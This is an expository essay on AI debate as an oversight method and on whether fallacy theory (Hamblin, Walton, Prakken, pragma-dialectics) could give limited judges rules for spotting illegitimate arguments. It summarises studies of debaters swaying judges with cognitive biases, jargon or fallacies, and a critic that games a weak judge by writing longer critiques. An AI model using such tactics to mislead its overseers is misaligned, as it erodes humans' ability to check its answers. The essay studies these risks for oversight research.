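# Fallacy as Rule Violation in AI Debate for Oversight

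## AI debate, fallacies and the question of a legitimate argument

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer or check unaided. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner. The judge is usually a person, though researchers often put a weaker AI model in that role. The verdict decides the debaters' reward in training, so over many debates a system learns to argue in whatever way wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

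A debater can win by exposing a real error or by misleading the judge. One tradition in the theory of argument defines a fallacy as a move that breaks the rules of a dialogue and blocks its progress. If that definition carries over to AI debate, a judge could assess whether a debater had argued legitimately without first knowing who was right.

### How the debate works

People can train an AI system by showing it what to do or by grading what it does. Grading fails when the work is too complicated for the grader. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. The finished paper depends on many small choices, each with several plausible options, and on unwritten requirements, such as not calculating hundreds of subgroup statistics and then reporting the most surprising one.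 Even an expert would struggle to check all of it. A second AI system could point out flaws, but a flaw may be as hard to assess as the work, and the criticism may have flaws of its own. Irving and colleagues arrived at debate by letting criticisms be criticised in turn until the judge has something simple enough to decide.

In the basic version of AI debate, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit. A judge reads the exchange and names a winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. After training, the system can give its answer without holding a debate.

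Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind. The judge has followed only the line of argument that two capable opponents chose to contest, without comparing every possible destination.

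The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, a debater's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as it can, because a capable opponent will expose anything else. A theorem about idealised debaters supports the claim, but Irving and colleagues treated it as an empirical claim that could fail for some judges and questions.

Their own experiment used pixels instead of words. Two debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, an image classifier that saw nothing else. One debater wanted the classifier to identify the digit correctly, and the other wanted it to be wrong. Given six random pixels, the classifier was correct 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels and each had to declare its digit beforehand, the honest side won 88.9% of the games. Without the declaration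 it won 74.4%, but any wrong guess by the classifier then counted as a win for the dishonest side, so the declaration alone may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result is an early hint that a rule of conduct, in this case that debaters must state their claim and stick to it, can help a judge reach the truth. However, the debaters could not lie about a pixel, which removes most of what makes arguments in words hard to judge.

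In the original proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Most later experiments assign one debater the correct answer to defend and the other a wrong one. The usual names for them, "honest debater" and "dishonest debater", refer only to the answer each one defends, not to how fairly each one argues.

### What a limited judge has to go on

Recent results with human judges are moderately encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about little-known developments in science and technology, then showed them a debate between two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5. The share of correct judgments rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, though more than two in five were still wrong. A single AI adviser arguing for one answer did not improve accuracy. Judges cannot always correct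 their errors by looking things up. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found that participants who did their own online research became more confident in an AI system's answers even when those answers were incorrect.

The way a case is put can sway a judge in that position. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one AI-written debate about a detective story and name the culprit. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness of human judgment, with extra length, needless jargon, an early anchoring claim or outright fallacies. The rewritten side gained 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it accused the culprit or an innocent suspect.

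The fallacious speeches drew on seven textbook patterns, among them the straw man, which distorts an opponent's view to make it easier to refute. On their own, the fallacies shifted verdicts by 7.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.9 to 18.0, so the experiment does not establish that they sway judges. The researchers also kept only rewritten debates that had moved at least one of six AI judges, so the manipulations tested already had some promise of working. Only 30% of readers could say which side had received the treatment, which may be more telling than the shift in verdicts. Readers who could identify the treated side were less likely to choose it (48% against 63%). They may have been more careful readers, but the difference is what one would expect if spotting a manipulation helps people resist it.

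Training rewards a debater for exploiting any weakness it finds in the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to act as a critic, arguing that the solution is wrong. A weaker model served as judge. In early runs, the critiques grew steadily longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A 150-word limit, with a penalty for exceeding it, restored the balance. Under that limit, the judge stayed reliable for much longer than when the solver trained without a critic.

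Rewarding honesty directly would be simpler, but Irving and colleagues pointed out that nobody has a definition of honesty that a training process could apply. If both debaters earned a reward for seeming honest, they could agree on a consistent set of lies. Irving and colleagues instead suggested telling the judge to punish misleading behaviour once the opponent has exposed it, even if the original question then goes unanswered. Liu and colleagues propose a similar approach, which they have not tried, in which judges might assess evidence, logical validity and replies to counterarguments before deciding. Both suggestions depend on some account of what counts as arguing badly.

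Treating fallacies as rule violations is attractive because checking conduct can be easier than checking content. An amateur watching two Go professionals can confirm that every move is legal and count the score to see who won, even with little idea which moves were good. But a debate has no equivalent score, so a judge who had confirmed that both sides followed the rules would still have to decide who won.

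### Why validity is the wrong test

The obvious candidate for a test of conduct comes from logic. On an older definition, a fallacy is an argument that seems valid but is not, where "valid" means that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. In 1970, the logician Charles Hamblin called this view nearly universal. Hansen (2002) reviewed the textbooks and earlier works on logic and found almost no support for Hamblin's claim, but the definition is still a convenient starting point.

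Checking whether a conclusion follows from its premises would be well suited to a judge who doesn't know the subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof in category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, in which the debaters agree on three statements and disagree about whether a fourth follows. A judge who has never met the technical terms may still be able to see that it does.

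A valid argument can still be fallacious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives an example from the philosopher John Biro. All members of the committee are old Etonians (former pupils of the English school Eton); Fortesque is a member; so Fortesque is an old Etonian. This is valid, but if the only way to establish the first premise is to check every member, including Fortesque, anyone who doubts the conclusion has the same grounds to doubt the premise. The argument then begs the question. If a bylaw admits only old Etonians, however, the premise can be established without checking Fortesque, and the same argument is a good one. Both versions have the same logical form, so a judge who checked only the form would accept both. A debater could exploit this by putting its answer in a premise and then deriving it as the conclusion.

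The test also rules out some reasonable arguments. Suppose a toxicologist, speaking within her own field, reports that a compound is harmless at a certain dose, and someone concludes that it is. Experts make mistakes, so the premises could be true and the conclusion false. That makes the argument invalid, and anyone to whom it seemed valid would have to call it a fallacy. Yet it creates a reasonable presumption that stands until there is good reason to doubt it, such as evidence that she was speaking off the cuff about a substance she had never studied. Bob's point about the passport service is similar, because a two-week service makes Bali possible again without guaranteeing that the passport will come. A ban on invalid arguments would rule out most of what a debater could usefully tell a judge about medicine or history.

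Suppose we loosen the standard and define a fallacy as an argument that seems strong but is weak. The toxicologist's argument then no longer counts as a fallacy. But the definition still fails to count the committee's argument as one, because that argument is valid, and no argument supports its conclusion more strongly than a valid one.

Hamblin wrote that "We have no theory of fallacy at all" (quoted in Mackenzie 2011, *What Hamblin's Book Fallacies Was About*). He proposed looking at the dialogue in which an argument occurs, with its rules for what each party may say next and its public record of what each has accepted. On this view, a fallacy is a failure to follow the rules of reasonable dialogue, so a valid argument can be fallacious and an invalid one need not be.

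### The case in four premises

Could that idea supply the standard that AI debate lacks? Nobody has published an argument for it in quite the following form, which is a reconstruction of what would have to be true:

1. An AI debate is a dialogue with a goal from which rules follow.
2. Someone in the protocol can recognise violations of those rules and act on them.
3. Enforcing the rules makes correct answers win more often.
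4. Enforcing the rules does not defeat honest debaters.

If all four hold, a judge can treat an argument that breaks no rule as legitimate, and has good reason to penalise one that breaks a rule.

Every debate protocol has rules, but the first premise requires rules that follow from the goal of the exchange. Li and colleagues describe a protocol as "rules of the game" that constrain the debaters and specify how the judge should evaluate them. In the formal model of *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), the designer fixes some rules and leaves others to the judge. A program can stop a debate after a set number of rounds, but it takes a judge to stop it when the debaters have nothing relevant left to say. A rule set by the designer need not follow from the goal of the exchange. For example, a critique that exceeds a 150-word limit breaks a rule without committing a fallacy.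 The premise needs the purpose of the exchange to explain why a straw man is illegitimate, and the participants do not obviously share a purpose, since the designer wants a correct verdict and each debater wants to win.

The second premise requires someone or something to detect violations, and there are three candidates: software, the opponent and the judge. Software can count words more reliably than it can detect a question-begging premise. The opponent probably understands the subject well enough to catch a violation, but gains from alleging one whether or not it occurred. The judge has no stake in the result, but the judge's limited understanding is the reason for the debate, and most readers in the detective-story experiment could not tell which side had been doctored.

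That experiment also bears on the third premise. The manipulative styles helped whichever side used them, so removing them from both sides would improve verdicts only if dishonest debaters relied on them more than honest ones. Dishonest debaters might well do so, since they have fewer good arguments, but Liu and colleagues could not test this because they assigned the styles to both sides. A dishonest debater may also not need to break a rule. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), says that the success of debate depends partly on solving the problem of obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false conclusion whose faulty step neither debater can find.

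The fourth premise is easy to confuse with the third, but one can hold without the other. Suppose that honest debaters win 60 debates in 100, and that a new rule turns 15 of their losses into wins and 5 of their wins into losses. Correct answers now win 70 times, but the side that was right has lost five debates because of the rule. Debaters who have done nothing wrong can lose this way if a rule is blunt. Kenton and colleagues, for example, acknowledge that their word limit keeps the critic from making points that need more room. A sensible rule can also make an honest debater lose over a mistake. In the holiday debate, Irving and colleagues say that Alice should lose if she drops Alaska halfway through and switches to Hawaii, because Bali was a sufficient answer to her original claim. Hawaii might still be the best destination. They reply that they care about what fully trained debaters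 would do, and such a debater would have opened with Hawaii. That is a fair reply if the verdict is only a training signal, since the loss teaches Alice to choose better next time, but it is much less help to someone who has to book a holiday based on this one debate.

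## Fallacy as the violation of a rule of dialogue

Hamblin's proposal needs an exact definition of a dialogue, because nobody can check a move against unwritten rules. He called his regulated conversations dialectical systems. *Wittgenstein's Influence On Hamblin's Concept Of 'Dialectical'* (2010) quotes the definition of a dialectical system as "no more nor less than a regulated dialogue or family of dialogues". According to course notes from McMaster University, Hamblin described three of these systems and used them to explain begging the question as a breach of the rules.

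Later writers developed the idea into two rival accounts of fallacy, Douglas Walton's and the pragma-dialectics of Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst in Amsterdam. The accounts differ on which moves are fallacies, so a debater who ignores a question can commit a fallacy under one but not the other.

### The parts of a dialogue game

A dialogue game specifies when a remark is appropriate, whereas a logic specifies when a conclusion follows. On the usual view, a remark is appropriate if it furthers the goal of the dialogue. Prakken's *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (2006) reviews games whose goal is to resolve a difference of opinion. Walton named this kind of exchange a persuasion dialogue, in which each party tries to prove its thesis from premises the other accepts. Under Walton and Erik Krabbe's 1995 definition, the conflict is resolved once everyone shares the same view, though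 each participant wants that view to be their own.

Each player has a commitment store, the public record of what that player has asserted or conceded and must defend or retract. As Macagno (2008) explains in *Dialectical Relevance and Dialogical Context in Walton's Pragmatic Theory*, Hamblin did not require the statements in a store to be consistent, but an opponent could challenge any inconsistency. Commitments are not beliefs, so a defendant who knows he is guilty is still committed to being innocent if he pleads innocence. This suits AI debate, because a judge can read what a debater has asserted but cannot easily find out what it believes.

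*Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (Prakken, 2005) defines a game with five kinds of move. Every reply either attacks an earlier move or surrenders to it. In the table, φ stands for any statement.

| Move | Effect on the speaker's store | Replies that attack it | Replies that surrender to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim φ | Adds φ | Ask why φ | Concede φ |
| Ask why φ | None | Give an argument for φ | Retract φ |
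| Give an argument | Adds its premises and conclusion | Ask why a premise holds, or give a counterargument that defeats it | Concede a premise or the conclusion |
| Concede φ | Adds φ | None | None |
| Retract φ | Removes φ | None | None |

If C is the speaker's commitment store before the move, claiming or conceding φ changes it to C ∪ {φ}, and retracting φ changes it to C − {φ}. Asking "why?" doesn't change it, so a player can challenge everything the opponent says without taking on any commitments.

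After the opening move, every move must reply to something the other player has said, in a way the table allows. Players may not give the same reply to the same move twice or take back a surrender. They may return to an earlier move and try a different reply, and they may postpone a reply, sometimes indefinitely. Stricter versions of the game add rules. One requires every reply to be capable of changing who is winning. Others require players to keep their commitments consistent and forbid them to challenge anything that follows from those commitments.

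Philosophers usually end such a dialogue when the opponent concedes the main claim or the proponent (the player defending it) withdraws it. A stubborn player can therefore avoid defeat by never giving in. To prevent this, Prakken defined a winner at every point in the dialogue. An attacking move is "in" if the other player has surrendered to it or if every attack on it is "out", so a move that nobody has attacked is in. Otherwise it is out. The opening claim gets a status in the same way, and the proponent is currently winning if it is in. So a player who opens with a claim and does not answer when asked why is losing.

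He also proved that this way of scoring agrees with logic under certain conditions. The dialogue must be finite, nobody can have surrendered any point, and the players must have made every counterargument available from the premises stated so far. The proponent is then winning exactly when those premises, excluding any that a player has failed to defend, justify the opening claim. The remaining premises can still include false ones that nobody challenged.

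Adding sensible rules can break this agreement. In one of Prakken's examples, a player supports a point with one reason and later offers a different reason for the same point. The opponent then builds an objection on the denial of the first reason. The player could answer well by accepting the denial and showing that the objection still fails. But the player is still committed to the first reason, so accepting its denial would break the consistency rule. The player cannot retract the first reason either, because the retraction would no longer affect who is winning and the relevance rule forbids it. Together, the two rules stop a player who ought to win from giving the good answer. The example is abstract, but it suggests that enforcing rules can sometimes defeat an honest debater.

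Prakken thought that human players could often be trusted to use good sense. He was more concerned about software with programmed self-interest, which "will explore the entire space of possibilities to avoid losing", a description that also fits a debater trained to win.

### A dispute about ice in a glass

Suppose an ice cube floats in a glass of fresh water, and two debaters disagree about whether the water level will rise when the cube melts. Ruth correctly argues that it will not, while Dan argues that it will. A floating cube displaces its own weight of water and melts into exactly that weight, so the meltwater fills the space that the submerged part of the cube had taken up. The debaters' moves come from the list in Prakken's review, where a player can also use a retraction to declare that they never held a view.

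| Move | Dan's store afterwards | Ruth's store afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dan claims that the level rises. | The level rises. | Empty |
| 2. Ruth asks why. | The level rises. | Empty |
| 3. Dan argues that the level rises because the surface ends up higher. | The level rises. The surface ends up higher. | Empty |
| 4. Ruth argues that the level stays the same, because the cube displaces its own weight of water and melts into that weight. | The level rises. The surface ends up higher. | The level stays the same. The cube displaces its own weight. The cube melts into that weight. |
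| 5. Dan objects that Ruth thinks ice takes up no room, when anyone can see that it does. | The level rises. The surface ends up higher. Ice takes up room. | The level stays the same. The cube displaces its own weight. The cube melts into that weight. |
| 6. Ruth denies holding that ice takes up no room. | The level rises. The surface ends up higher. Ice takes up room. | The level stays the same. The cube displaces its own weight. The cube melts into that weight. |
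| 7. Dan concedes that the cube melts into its own weight of water. | The level rises. The surface ends up higher. Ice takes up room. The cube melts into its own weight. | The level stays the same. The cube displaces its own weight. The cube melts into that weight. |

Dan begs the question at move 3. Ruth asked for a reason to believe that the level rises, and his premise restates that thesis in different words. A judge who knows no physics can catch this from the record by noticing that the two entries in Dan's store mean the same thing. A program that compared only the wording would classify them as separate statements and count the premise as a reason.

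Prakken's game has no rule against this move. Any argument counts as an answer to "why?", so Dan is briefly winning after move 3. If Ruth asked why the surface ends up higher, he could reply that the level rises, and they could repeat this exchange indefinitely unless the underlying logic ruled out arguing from a statement to itself. A designer who wants to forbid begging the question has to add a rule, such as one against answering a challenge with the challenged statement.

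Move 5 is a straw man. Dan attributes to Ruth the claim that ice takes up no room, which is not in her store, and refutes that. The existing rules are enough to forbid this, because a counterargument must contradict the conclusion or a premise of the argument it attacks, or show that the inference fails, and "ice takes up room" does none of these to move 4. Ruth is therefore still winning. But if whoever enforces the rules lets the move through, it counts as an unanswered attack on Ruth's argument. This reinstates Dan's argument at move 3, and he is winning again on the basis of an empty reason and a misrepresentation.

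A player's commitments can go beyond the entries in her store, which can make a straw man harder to check for. Suppose Dan had said that, on Ruth's view, a cube ten times the size would not raise the level either. Ruth never said so, but it follows from her premises as long as the larger cube floats, so Dan would be describing her position fairly. Both debaters also assume, without saying so, that the water is fresh, which matters because ice made from fresh water raises the level slightly when it melts in salt water. Walton allowed for such assumptions by giving each store a "dark side" of unstated commitments. If a player denies one of them, it moves to the "light side", where the parties can argue about it. But a judge who doesn't know that salt makes a difference won't know to look for the assumption.

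Suppose instead that Dan had argued at move 3 that the level always rises because he watched it rise in three glasses of iced water. This is a hasty generalisation. His store would contain a report about three glasses and a general claim, which do not contradict each other. His premise does not restate the disputed thesis, and he has not misrepresented Ruth. His observations could be accurate, because in a glass packed with ice down to the bottom, some of the cubes rest on others instead of floating, and the level does rise as they melt. The mistake is the step from those glasses to all glasses, and a judge needs to know something about ice to see it.

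Prakken acknowledged a similar limit in his rule on relevance, which depends only on the structure of a dialogue. Under that rule, "You owe me 50,000 dollars since the earth is round" could be a relevant reply.

### Walton's definition

Walton wanted a definition that would cover errors of this sort as well. In *A Pragmatic Theory of Fallacy* (1995), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, a fallacy has five features:

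1. It is an argument, or at least purports to be one.
2. It falls short of some standard of correctness.
3. Someone uses it in a dialogue.
4. It has a semblance of correctness.
5. It poses a serious problem for achieving the goal of the dialogue.

His short definition of a fallacy is "a deceptively bad argument that impedes the progress of a dialogue". Whether an argument is a fallacy therefore depends partly on its audience, since an argument that fools nobody fails the fourth condition. Dan's hasty generalisation qualifies if it fools someone whose agreement matters. Dan's begged question is a less clear case, since "The level rises because the surface ends up higher" is so weak that it might fool nobody. The same argument could well pass as physics if it were put in technical language, with a free surface that "equilibrates at a greater height".

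Walton sorted fallacies into two kinds. A paralogism is an error of reasoning, typically one that fails to meet a requirement of a standard pattern of argument. A sophism is a tactic for getting the better of the other party unfairly. His paralogisms include the straw man, the slippery slope and the faulty analogy, and his sophisms include begging the question, equivocation and hasty generalisation. He called lesser faults blunders and did not count them as fallacies. One way he distinguished the two was by intention, treating an argument used to deceive as a fallacy and an unintended breach as a blunder.

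The divisions are hard to apply. Dufour (2020), in *What Makes a Fallacy Serious?*, points out that Walton never gave a criterion for how serious a problem must be. Nor did Walton settle what part intention plays. By 2013 he held that intention did not really matter for deciding whether an argument was fallacious, since an observer can only infer it from outside evidence, yet he still described sophisms in terms of trickery. Dufour rightly objects that people who use a sophism need no evidence to know they are doing so, but the judge in an AI debate is always an observer. If Dan were a language model, the judge would have no simple way to tell whether move 5 was a trick or a misreading, and the damage to the debate would be the same either way.

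### Patterns of argument and the questions that test them

The standard patterns behind paralogisms are argumentation schemes, which are common forms of defeasible argument. A defeasible argument supports its conclusion until something defeats it. Each scheme comes with critical questions that test a particular use of it. Walton (2010), in *Why Fallacies Appear to be Better Arguments Than They Are*, gives a simple version of the appeal to expert opinion. Its premises are that a source is an expert in the field a statement belongs to and that the source asserts the statement is true. Its conclusion is that the statement is true.

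Suppose that Dan tries this. A glaciologist has said that melting ice raises the water level, he argues, so the level in the glass will rise. Ruth has six questions available:

- **Expertise:** How credible is the glaciologist as an expert?
- **Field:** Is she an expert in the field that this claim belongs to?
- **Opinion:** What did she assert that implies the claim?
- **Trustworthiness:** Is she personally reliable?
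- **Consistency:** Does the claim agree with what other experts say?
- **Backup evidence:** Does her assertion rest on evidence?

The argument fails on the third question, because the glaciologist was talking about ice sheets on land, whose meltwater runs into the sea and adds to it. She said nothing about a floating ice cube, so her claim doesn't imply that the water level in the glass will rise.

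The six questions place the burden of proof on different sides. If Ruth asks about expertise, field, opinion or backup evidence, Dan must give an adequate answer or his argument fails. If she suggests that the glaciologist is dishonest or that other experts disagree, she must supply some evidence first. This difference is useful in a debate where both sides want to win, because without it a debater could defeat any appeal to an expert by hinting at bias, and the other side would have to prove there was none.

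An argument that fails one of these tests is weak, but not necessarily fallacious. In Walton's example, a film star endorses a skin cream. If the advertiser presents her as a medical expert and she is not one, the argument has a false premise, but Walton hesitates to call that a fallacy. He considers it a more serious fault to cut off questions. If Ruth asked what the glaciologist had actually said, and Dan replied that Ruth was no glaciologist, his reply would be accurate but still fallacious, because it treats the expert's word as beyond question.

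Walton also used schemes to explain why bad arguments look good. People often defer to expert opinion as a shortcut. This is frequently reasonable, but it takes them from "an expert said so" to "it is true" without asking any of the critical questions. A judge in an AI debate is tempted to take the same shortcut. The critical questions help the judge resist it, since a person who knows nothing about buoyancy can still see that Ruth asked what the glaciologist had said and that Dan did not tell her. They help less if Dan makes up a quotation that sounds right.

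### Ten rules for a critical discussion

Pragma-dialectics starts from an ideal, the critical discussion, in which two parties resolve a difference of opinion on its merits. The discussion has four stages. In the confrontation stage, the parties establish that they disagree. In the opening stage, they settle their common ground. In the argumentation stage, they defend their positions against doubt and criticism. In the concluding stage, they determine how far they have resolved the difference.

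van Eemeren and Garssen (2023), in *The Pragma-Dialectical Approach to the Fallacies Revisited*, give the latest version of the code of conduct for such a discussion. A "standpoint" is a position that a party has taken on the issue. The words in quotation marks are theirs, and the examples apply the rules to the dispute about the ice cube.

| Rule | What it requires | How Dan could break it |
|---|---|---|
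| 1. Freedom | Parties "may not prevent each other from advancing standpoints or calling standpoints into question". | He declares that his claim is not open to question. |
| 2. Obligation to defend | Anyone who takes a position "may not refuse to defend this standpoint when requested to do so". | He will not give a reason why the level rises. |
| 3. Standpoint | An attack on the opponent's position may not target a view that the opponent has not "actually" put forward. | He refutes the view that ice takes up no room. |
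| 4. Relevance | A defence may not consist of "non-argumentation or argumentation that is not relevant to the standpoint". | He describes how careful his answers always are. |
| 5. Unexpressed premise | Parties may not "falsely attribute unexpressed premises to the other party". They also may not "disown responsibility for their own unexpressed premises". | He says that Ruth is assuming that ice weighs nothing. |
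| 6. Starting point | Parties may not "falsely present something as an accepted starting point". Nor may they "falsely deny that something is an accepted starting point". | He treats it as agreed that the surface ends up higher. |
| 7. Validity | Reasoning that a party spells out in full "may not be invalid in a logical sense". | He argues that if the level rises there is more liquid in the glass, that there is more liquid, and so that the level rises. |
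| 8. Argument scheme | Where the reasoning is not spelled out in full, a defence is conclusive only if it proceeds "by means of appropriate argument schemes that are applied correctly". | He generalises from three glasses. |
| 9. Concluding | "Inconclusive defences of standpoints may not lead to maintaining these standpoints". After a conclusive defence, the other party must give up its doubts. | He has failed to defend his claim and goes on making it. |
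| 10. Language use | Formulations may not be "insufficiently clear or confusingly ambiguous", and parties "may not deliberately misinterpret the other party's formulations". | He uses "level" for the surface of the water and then for the top of the cube. |

Any violation of these rules is a fallacy, whichever party commits it and at whatever stage. Logical validity appears only in rule 7, which applies only to reasoning that a party has made fully explicit. Most arguments in ordinary discussion leave something out, so they fall under rule 8 instead.

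The scheme reclassifies some familiar fallacies. Textbooks usually treat the improper appeal to authority as one fallacy, but van Eemeren and Garssen find at least three different faults in it. A speaker who says "You can take it from me" offers a personal guarantee instead of a defence, which breaks rule 2. A speaker who defends a position only by parading their own qualities breaks rule 4, and one who cites an authority from the wrong field breaks rule 8. To correct these faults, the first speaker needs to give an argument, the second a relevant argument, and the third a better source. The rules also cover fallacies that had no traditional name, such as presenting a premise as self-evident when it is not, or treating a successful defence as if it settled the matter absolutely.

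Real arguers want to win as well as to be reasonable. Van Eemeren later added this to the theory as strategic manoeuvring, the attempt to be effective while staying within the rules. Arguers do this through the topics they select, how they adapt to their audience and how they present their case. Ruth might legitimately use a bathtub to explain displacement because the judge doesn't know physics. When the wish to persuade leads an arguer to break a rule, the manoeuvring "derails" and the result is a fallacy. Each kind of fallacy shares its technique with legitimate arguments, which helps to explain why people miss it. A judge therefore has to identify the rule a debater broke, and can't simply penalise the debater for adapting to the audience.

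### Where the two accounts disagree

Walton's main complaint about pragma-dialectics was that it counts too many things as fallacies. A vague phrase breaks rule 10, so it is a fallacy in the same sense as a deliberate equivocation on which a whole argument depends. Walton would have called the vague phrase a blunder. The difference matters to a judge who has to penalise violations, because almost any long speech contains an unclear sentence. Pragma-dialectics gives the judge many fallacies and no way to rank them, while Walton's account gives fewer but no test for how serious a fault has to be to count as a fallacy.

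The accounts also differ on whether a fallacy must look like a good argument. Walton kept that condition, but van Eemeren and Grootendorst left it out because what looks correct varies from person to person. Dan's unconvincing, question-begging argument at move 3 is therefore a fallacy under their rules whether or not anyone falls for it. Their version is easier to apply in AI debate, because under Walton's the judge would often have to say whether an argument looks correct, and the argument may have deceived the judge.

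The ten rules of pragma-dialectics cover any move in a discussion, including a threat that stops the other party from speaking or a refusal to answer, so they are closer to a code of conduct than to a branch of logic. Walton requires a fallacy to at least purport to be an argument, which makes his definition closer to the traditional idea of a fallacy as bad reasoning.

Walton and the pragma-dialecticians also disagree about how many kinds of dialogue there are. Walton recognised several, each with its own goal and standards, so an argument could be acceptable in a negotiation but fallacious in a persuasion dialogue. Pragma-dialecticians judge arguments in every field against a single ideal. In *The Contextuality of Fallacies* (2007), van Eemeren and Houtlosser objected that Walton's dialogue types confuse a description of how people actually talk in some setting with a norm for how they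 ought to argue.

Walton also objected to the foundations. According to Hundleby (2024), in *The Douglas Walton Reader*, he was dissatisfied that pragma-dialectics defines fallacies as rule violations without independently justifying the rules. Van Eemeren and Garssen do justify each rule, on the grounds that breaking it obstructs a resolution on the merits. If a party misstates the position under attack, for example, the real disagreement remains when the discussion ends. They add that rules must also be acceptable to the people who argue under them, and they have run experiments to test whether these rules are. The first part of this answer is convincing to someone who already wants to resolve a disagreement on its merits, but less convincing to someone who mainly wants to know what is true. Philosophers who define fallacies by their failure to justify belief have pressed that point.

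### What follows when a debater ignores a question

Suppose that Ruth asks why the level rises and Dan, instead of answering, talks about something else.

In Prakken's game, Dan has broken no rule, because players may postpone their replies, but he is losing for as long as the question stands. The penalty is automatic, so nobody has to decide whether he was being evasive. Its weakness is that he can escape it by giving any reason at all, as he did at move 3. A debater trained under this scoring would learn to always say something, whether or not it answers the question.

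Under pragma-dialectics, Dan committed a fallacy because he broke rule 2 by refusing to defend his position when Ruth asked him to. It is a fallacy even though he gave no argument and his silence deceived nobody. But if Ruth had asked how much the cube weighed, rule 2 would not have required an answer, because Dan had taken no position on its weight. None of the ten rules requires a party to answer every question. If one did, a debater could use up the opponent's turns by asking for one detail after another.

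Walton's definition gives a less definite result. Silence is not a purported argument, so it fails the first of his five conditions. If Dan instead argued for some other conclusion, such as that ice is colder than water, he would be committing what Walton counted as a sophism, arguing beside the point. To be a fallacy, the argument would still have to look like an answer and seriously obstruct the discussion. Ignoring a challenge to the main claim probably does obstruct it, while ignoring a minor query probably does not. On this account, a debater who says nothing may fare better than one who changes the subject, even though both leave the judge without an answer.

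Ignoring a question can also be right. Suppose Dan asks Ruth whether she has stopped overlooking the weight of the ice. Whether she says yes or no, she admits to having overlooked it. This is the fallacy of many questions. On Walton's analysis, Dan may ask the question only if Ruth has already accepted, earlier in the dialogue, that she once overlooked the weight. Ruth's store contains no such admission, and her argument at move 4 is entirely about weight. A rule that penalised every unanswered question would penalise her for ignoring this one.

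## Whether an AI debate is the kind of dialogue the rules were written for

Both accounts of fallacy assume two parties who are trying to convince each other. Walton's co-author Krabbe describes a critical discussion as one in which "each side is supposed to try seriously to convince the other". In an AI debate, Dan gains nothing by convincing Ruth, because his reward depends on a judge who may say nothing until the end. In most experiments, researchers also assign each debater an answer to defend, and in some, the debaters are not allowed to give it up. The case for using fallacy theory here began from the premise that an AI debate has a goal from which rules follow. If the rules exist to help two people settle a disagreement between themselves, they may not follow from that goal.

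### Walton's types of dialogue

Walton classified dialogues by the situation that starts them, what each participant wants and what the dialogue as a whole is for. In *Informal Logic*, he sets out six main types, roughly as follows.

| Type | What starts it | What each participant wants | What the dialogue is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | A conflict of opinions | To persuade the other party | Resolving or clarifying the issue |
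| Inquiry | A need for proof | To find and verify evidence | Proving or disproving a hypothesis |
| Negotiation | A conflict of interests | To get what they most want | A settlement both can live with |
| Information-seeking | A need for information | To acquire or give information | Exchanging information |
| Deliberation | A practical choice | To coordinate goals and actions | Deciding on the best course of action |
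| Quarrel | A personal conflict | To hit out at the opponent | Bringing out the deeper basis of the conflict |

The type of dialogue matters because a move can be acceptable in one type and fallacious in another. A threat may help two negotiators reach a settlement, but it has no place in a persuasion dialogue because it gives nobody a reason to believe a claim. An inquiry builds each conclusion on premises that are already better established, so a circular argument defeats its purpose, whereas people who are quarrelling hardly notice one.

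In a persuasion dialogue, each participant wants to win the other over, and the dialogue can still serve to resolve the issue. So an AI debate could have a goal of its own even though the designer wants a correct verdict and the debaters want to win. But Walton also gave each participant a duty to cooperate with the other's attempt to prove its case, by giving "helpful and honest replies" to questions so that the other can use the answers as premises. He held that to criticize an argument as bad is always to say that the arguer failed to pursue their own goal in the dialogue or to cooperate with the other party's. A debater in a zero-sum game has no incentive to cooperate in this way, since any useful admission helps its opponent win.

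Debate is missing from the table. Walton ranked formal debate a step above the quarrel, because a third party decides the result and procedural rules restrain the worst attacks. But its purpose is to win by impressing the audience or referee, and its rules are often so permissive that people praise a fallacious move as good tactics. In *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies* (1993), Walton added that debate shares some elements of the critical discussion and that a good debate should come close to being one. Walton and Krabbe (1995) allowed for such hybrids, writing that everyday discussions can be "mixed composites of more than one normative model".

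An AI debate fits this description of debate better than it fits any row of the table. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to borrow the rules of debate, because ordinary debating rules permit much of what the judge needs protection from. But the designer of an AI debate can write stricter rules than those of a debating society or a parliament.

### When one kind of dialogue turns into another

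Walton explained many fallacies as illicit shifts from one type of dialogue to another before he settled on defining a fallacy as a deceptively bad argument that impedes a dialogue. In one of his examples, from the Canadian House of Commons in December 1989, opposition leader John Turner asked the finance minister why he did not apply a planned sales tax to all the lies the minister's party had told in the last election, saying this would make the deficit disappear overnight. The minister replied that he had heard no question, only "needless abuse". Walton judged that Turner had shifted from a debate about the tax to a quarrel, and that the attack was fallacious because the exchange was meant to be a debate.

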